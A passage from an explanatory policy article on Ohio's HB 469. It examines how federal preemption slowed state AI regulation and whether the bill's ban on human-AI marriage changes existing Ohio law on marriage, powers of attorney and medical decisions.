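Claggett's committee has heard the general case for waiting. On 3 February, Thierer (2026) urged "patience and humility" in technology policy in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*. He was speaking for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, in support of a different bill that would limit state regulation of computing. He also praised a proposal for a commission to study new technologies, including where existing law already covers them. Applying this approach to HB 469 would mean finding out whether any Ohio court is likely to mistake an AI for a person before passing a law to prevent it.

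### Federal preemption and delay in Ohio

Claggett's wish to act soon put him at odds with Republican leaders in Washington. In June 2025, members of his committee from both parties wrote to Ohio's two US senators opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley, House Tech & Innovation Committee Urge Ohio Senators to Oppose* (2025). The US Senate removed the ten-year ban from a budget bill, but by November US House Republicans were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill. State Affairs reported that Claggett was among 280 state lawmakers who signed a letter to Congress opposing it.

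Claggett told State Affairs that he agreed with President Trump about having one national system "in the macro-philosophical sense", and he welcomed some federal legislation. But he would not "allow Ohioans to be damaged by AI in criminals' hands" in the meantime. These positions are consistent if he sees state law as a stopgap, and they fit his later hope that state bans on AI personhood would lead Congress to pass a national one.

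Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. WFMJ's *Ohio lawmakers challenge Trump's limits on state AI rules* explains that the order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and suggested that states with "onerous" rules could lose federal money, such as broadband funding. The order does not cancel any state law. Brianna Titone, a Colorado legislator whose AI law the order mentions, told States Newsroom that the president "doesn't have the authority to supersede state law" and that only Congress could do so. Still, WCPO reported in 2026 that the Justice Department was fighting Colorado over that law.

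Blessing and Christine Cockley, a Democratic member of Claggett's committee, quickly introduced resolutions against the order in the two chambers. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce was more sympathetic to the White House and wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, according to WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025). Claggett again took a middle position. Dalmar TV reports that he understood the order's reasoning and supported a single national policy in principle, but doubted that Congress would act quickly enough and did not plan to pause his committee's work.

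By spring he sounded more willing to wait. The White House had published a framework for national legislation, and Claggett wanted his committee to spend time reviewing it. State Affairs' *White House AI framework draws lawmakers' attention* (2026) quotes him as saying of Congress that "how fast they act has a bearing on how we act".

Claggett was right to doubt that Congress would move fast. In June, a bipartisan group in the US House proposed a framework that would let federal law preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. But Ohio moved no faster, and according to Trau it still had no substantial AI regulations in November.

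Ohio's legislative leaders gave several reasons for the delay when discussing AI bills in general. Senate President Rob McColley told WCPO that the committee process had to finish. Senate Democratic leader Nickie Antonio wanted to avoid "knee-jerk responses" and study the subject properly first. House Democratic leader Dani Isaacsohn thought regulation should come from the federal government, but he wanted Ohio to act because he expected nothing useful from Washington.

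Members were also divided over who should regulate AI. In an anonymous poll in March 2026, 40% of Republican respondents wanted states to regulate it and 28% preferred the federal government, while 73% of Democrats preferred the federal government. MSN's *Ohio lawmakers grappling with how to regulate AI* (2026) gives a total of 40 respondents. The percentages fit 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, so probably ten Republicans favored state regulation and seven favored federal regulation.

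House Speaker Matt Huffman's worry about federal power over interstate commerce is the most specific of the stated reasons, but it applies to some parts of HB 469 more than others. In the April article, Huffman left law enforcement and the protection of individuals to the states. States have also long decided who can marry and who can run a company they charter, so Ohio has a strong claim to legislate on those parts of the bill. Liability rules for software that companies sell nationwide are more vulnerable to a federal challenge. The declaration of nonsentience imposes no cost on any company, and it is hard to see how federal officials could call it onerous.

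## Marriage between a human and an AI

Section 1357.03 of HB 469, which drew most of the bill's publicity, bars marriage to an AI and any other "personal legal status analogous to marriage", and makes any attempted union void. A void marriage has no legal effect from the start, so nobody would need a divorce to end one.

The clause carries no penalty, and an Ohioan who held a wedding with a chatbot would not break any rule in HB 469. Fox News wrote that the bill would "make it illegal for AI systems to be treated like people", and Landymore wrote that it would "outlaw" marriage between a human and an AI, which both suggest a crime. However, under existing law in *Chapter 3101* of the Ohio Revised Code, anyone who solemnizes a marriage without a licence faces a $500 fine and up to six months in jail. A court would probably not apply that to a purely symbolic ceremony.

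### A spouse's powers over money and medical care

Claggett explained the clause in two interviews in October 2025. He told NBC4 that he was not talking about "marching down the aisle to some tune" with a robot. "That could happen, but that's not really what we're saying", he added, according to Landymore. The Daily Dot quotes him telling Cleveland.com much the same about Tesla's humanoid robot: "We're not talking about Optimus walking down the aisle". Columbus Navigator, a local news site, gives the NBC4 remark the same meaning but different wording, so his exact phrasing is uncertain.

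Claggett was concerned about the legal power that one spouse has over another. Landymore and Fox News both report, without quoting him directly, that he wanted to stop AI from holding power of attorney, the legal authority to make financial or medical decisions for another person. Brendan Steinhauser, who backed the bill's liability clauses, seems to have defended the marriage clause for the same reason, though Evans only paraphrases this argument and does not clearly attribute it to him.

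Marriage in Ohio mostly doesn't confer these powers, at least over money, though the argument assumes it does. A financial power of attorney requires a document separate from the marriage, which the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1337.22* defines as a "writing or other record" that grants authority to an agent. Under *Section 1337.25*, the person granting it must sign it or direct someone else to sign in their presence.

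A wedding does not give either spouse control of the other's savings. According to *Chapter 3103* of the Ohio Revised Code, "Neither husband nor wife has any interest in the property of the other", with exceptions for financial support, the right to stay in the family home after a death, and dower (a spouse's claim on part of the other's land). An Ohio appeals court repeated the rule in *State v. Garber*, which involved a truck leased to the husband alone. So even if Ohio let a man marry a chatbot, the marriage would not give the chatbot access to his bank account.

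Inheritance would have been a better example for Claggett. When someone dies without a will, the surviving spouse usually inherits at least part of the estate. A Reddit user quoted by The Daily Dot pointed out that an AI spouse "could inherit assets". If Ohio recognised the marriage but kept the bill's rule that an AI's assets count as those of the person responsible for it, a dead man's savings might go to the company behind his chatbot.

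Claggett's case is stronger on medical decisions, where marriage confers a power that few people would want a chatbot to have. Section 2133.08 of the Ohio Revised Code lists who may consent to withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from a patient who can no longer decide. A court-appointed guardian comes first, then the spouse, then the adult children, then the parents. Suppose a widower with two grown daughters had married a chatbot and now depended on a ventilator. If Ohio recognised the marriage and counted the chatbot as a spouse under this section, the chatbot would have priority over both daughters.

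But the spouse has this power only if two doctors agree that the patient is terminally ill or has been permanently unconscious for at least a year. It does not apply if the patient has left valid instructions for that situation or a valid health care power of attorney. The spouse must follow any wishes the patient expressed earlier, and the daughters could challenge the decision in probate court. The section also requires the decision-maker to be an "individual" of sound mind, a requirement a chatbot would have difficulty meeting even if it were legally married to the patient.

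### Power of attorney without marriage

Most people who want someone else to manage their affairs can appoint an agent, who need not be a relative. An AI could not take that role today. Section 1337.12 of the Ohio Revised Code allows a patient to choose "any competent adult" to make health care decisions, with some exceptions for doctors and care facility staff. This wording excludes both companies and machines.

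The rule for financial agents is looser. The agent must be a "person", but Section 1337.22 defines that word to include corporations, partnerships and "any other legal or commercial entity". A chatbot is not a legal entity, and HB 469's general bar on AI personhood would remove any doubt. But the company that runs the chatbot is one, so an elderly woman could give the company power of attorney over her savings, and the company could let its software choose her investments.

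HB 469 does not mention power of attorney, although FindLaw lists it among the things the bill would deny to AI. The bill would make the company responsible for harm and require it to supervise the software, but it would not require a human to make each decision. It also would not stop a son with power of attorney over his mother's medical care from asking a chatbot what to do and following its advice.

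In February 2026, after the marriage clause had attracted some ridicule, Claggett told the Statehouse News Bureau, in the outlet's paraphrase, that the bill was more about stopping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions and creating ethical problems. That aim is much broader than preventing AI spouses, and a marriage ban doesn't stop people from using AI in those decisions at work or at home. If Claggett wants a human to make such decisions, he could amend the power of attorney statutes to require an agent to personally approve each important one.

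### What the clause adds to existing law

Ohio already makes it impossible to marry an AI. Chapter 3101 of the Ohio Revised Code limits marriage to "male persons" and "female persons" aged eighteen or over, with an exception for some seventeen-year-olds. (The US Supreme Court made the chapter's requirement of one man and one woman unenforceable in 2015.) The word "persons" alone would not settle the matter, because the code's default definition, in Section 1.59, includes corporations. But a corporation is neither male nor female, and nobody thinks it can marry.

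The licensing rules are a more practical obstacle. Both parties must normally appear in person at a probate court, swear to their place of birth, name their parents if they know them, and show proof of age, such as a birth certificate or passport. Even if a court treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as its birth, ChatGPT would not turn eighteen until 2040. An applicant who lied to get around these rules would commit the offence of falsification, whether or not HB 469 became law.

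FindLaw concluded that none of the bill's provisions would appear to change existing law. That is wrong about the liability clauses but nearly right about marriage. The bill's general denial of personhood would add another barrier to marriage between a human and an AI, and section 1357.03 would repeat that barrier for marriage specifically.

The clause might still matter in unusual situations. Ohio courts generally recognise a marriage valid where it took place, unless it conflicts with a strong state policy. If another state or country began to allow marriages between people and AI systems, section 1357.03 would give an Ohio judge a clear reason to refuse recognition. It would also apply if a later legislature gave AI systems limited personhood, perhaps so that they could hold insurance, without considering marriage.

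The bill's wording on statuses "analogous to marriage" may fill another small gap. Chapter 3101 already voids official acts that extend the specific benefits of marriage to unmarried couples, but it refers to relationships "between persons", which, read literally, excludes a relationship with an AI. The wording is a precaution, since no Ohio official is known to have offered such a couple any benefits.

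### Ridicule and the Japanese wedding

The clause reached a national audience in October 2025, when Stephen Colbert joked about Claggett on *The Late Show*: "No wonder he's against technology, his name is 200 years old." Evans reports that Claggett took the jokes in stride and readily acknowledged that the clause was an "amusing" part of the bill. But after the committee hearing in November, he also read Evans a post on his phone about a Japanese woman who had married her AI boyfriend, and said, "It's actually happened, okay?"

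The post came from Polymarket, a betting site, which called the event the world's first marriage between a human and an AI. Evans's article dates the post 12 November. Claggett said the event had happened "just yesterday".

The wedding was real, but it was not legally binding and took place earlier than the post suggested. Rakshika (2025), in *Yes, AI do*, traces the story to a report by RSK Sanyo Broadcasting on 8 November, four days before the post. PTI's *Voice to vows Japanese woman weds her AI created partner* (2025) places the ceremony in the summer. The bride, a 32-year-old who first used the name Kano, had used ChatGPT to create a partner called Klaus. She later let Reuters identify her as Yurina Noguchi in *AI romance blooms as Japanese woman weds virtual partner of her dreams*.

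The woman turned to Klaus, an AI character, for comfort after a broken engagement. The Express Tribune's *AI wedding* reports that they exchanged up to 100 messages a day and that, by her account, he "proposed" in June. At the ceremony in the city of Okayama, which her parents attended, she wore augmented-reality glasses that projected the groom beside her, according to The Independent's *Woman ‘marries’ AI character in mixed-reality ceremony*. The company that organised the wedding specialises in weddings with "2D characters", so the claim that this one was a world first is doubtful. Landymore had already written in October that various people claimed to have married chatbots, some with elaborate mock weddings.

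Japan did not recognise the marriage, so Klaus gained no power over Noguchi's money or medical care. If she had held the ceremony in Columbus, the legal result would have been the same under current Ohio law, and HB 469 would not have stopped her from holding it. The example also fits poorly with Claggett's statement to reporters a month earlier that ceremonies were not really his concern. It shows that some people want to treat an AI as a spouse, and one of them may eventually ask a court to recognise the marriage. This is weak support for the clause, since the court would already have ample grounds to refuse.

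### A narrower ban, and relationships the bill leaves alone

Few of the bill's critics want to let people marry chatbots. Alexander and Simon object to declaring AI nonsentient, but they agree that humans should not be able to marry large language models such as ChatGPT. They propose a narrower law, such as one banning "contracts or ceremonies purporting to create legal marriage" with text-based models that generate their output piece by piece.

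Their version covers less technology than HB 469 but may restrict people more, because a ban on ceremonies could expose the participants to a penalty, whereas HB 469 lets anyone hold a ceremony and gives it no legal effect. Much would depend on the word "purporting", since Noguchi's wedding would be lawful if nobody present claimed it was legally valid. The limit to text-based models would also become outdated quickly, because people already talk to chatbots aloud and show them pictures. A better narrow clause would omit the technical description and state only that no marriage is valid unless both parties are human.

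That wording would also address their worry about patients with AI-driven brain implants, since these patients are plainly human. Claggett could add a sentence protecting any human with an implant or artificial limb without weakening his case.

Alexander and Simon also want laws to protect vulnerable people from predatory relationships with software, and from companies that manipulate emotionally dependent users. They cite a survey of about 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. Nineteen percent said that they or someone they knew had had a "romantic relationship" with an AI.

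Many students can know about the same relationship, so this question produces a much higher figure than one about the student alone, and the 19% is not the share of students who had dated an AI. If 1% of students had dated one, and each student knew 20 others well enough to hear about it, about 19% would answer yes, assuming the relationships were spread at random. The true rate could be well above 1%, but it cannot be determined from this question.

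Results from other surveys vary widely. In the Fractl survey of AI users, 22% said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, but only 3% considered one a romantic partner. Landymore mentions another survey in which nearly a third of US adults reported an "intimate or romantic" relationship with a chatbot. Age alone can't explain a gap this large. Differences in sampling and question wording probably account for much of it.

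HB 469 does not regulate these relationships. It sets no minimum age for companion chatbots, does not require them to disclose that they are not human, and does not prohibit designing one to make a lonely user dependent on it. The GUARD Act, the US Senate bill that Cory Scott recommended to the committee, addresses the problem more directly. According to FindLaw, it would require that disclosure and penalise companies whose chatbots present minors with inappropriate sexual content. Most of the students in the survey are too young to marry anyone in Ohio, so a ban on marrying an AI would not affect them.
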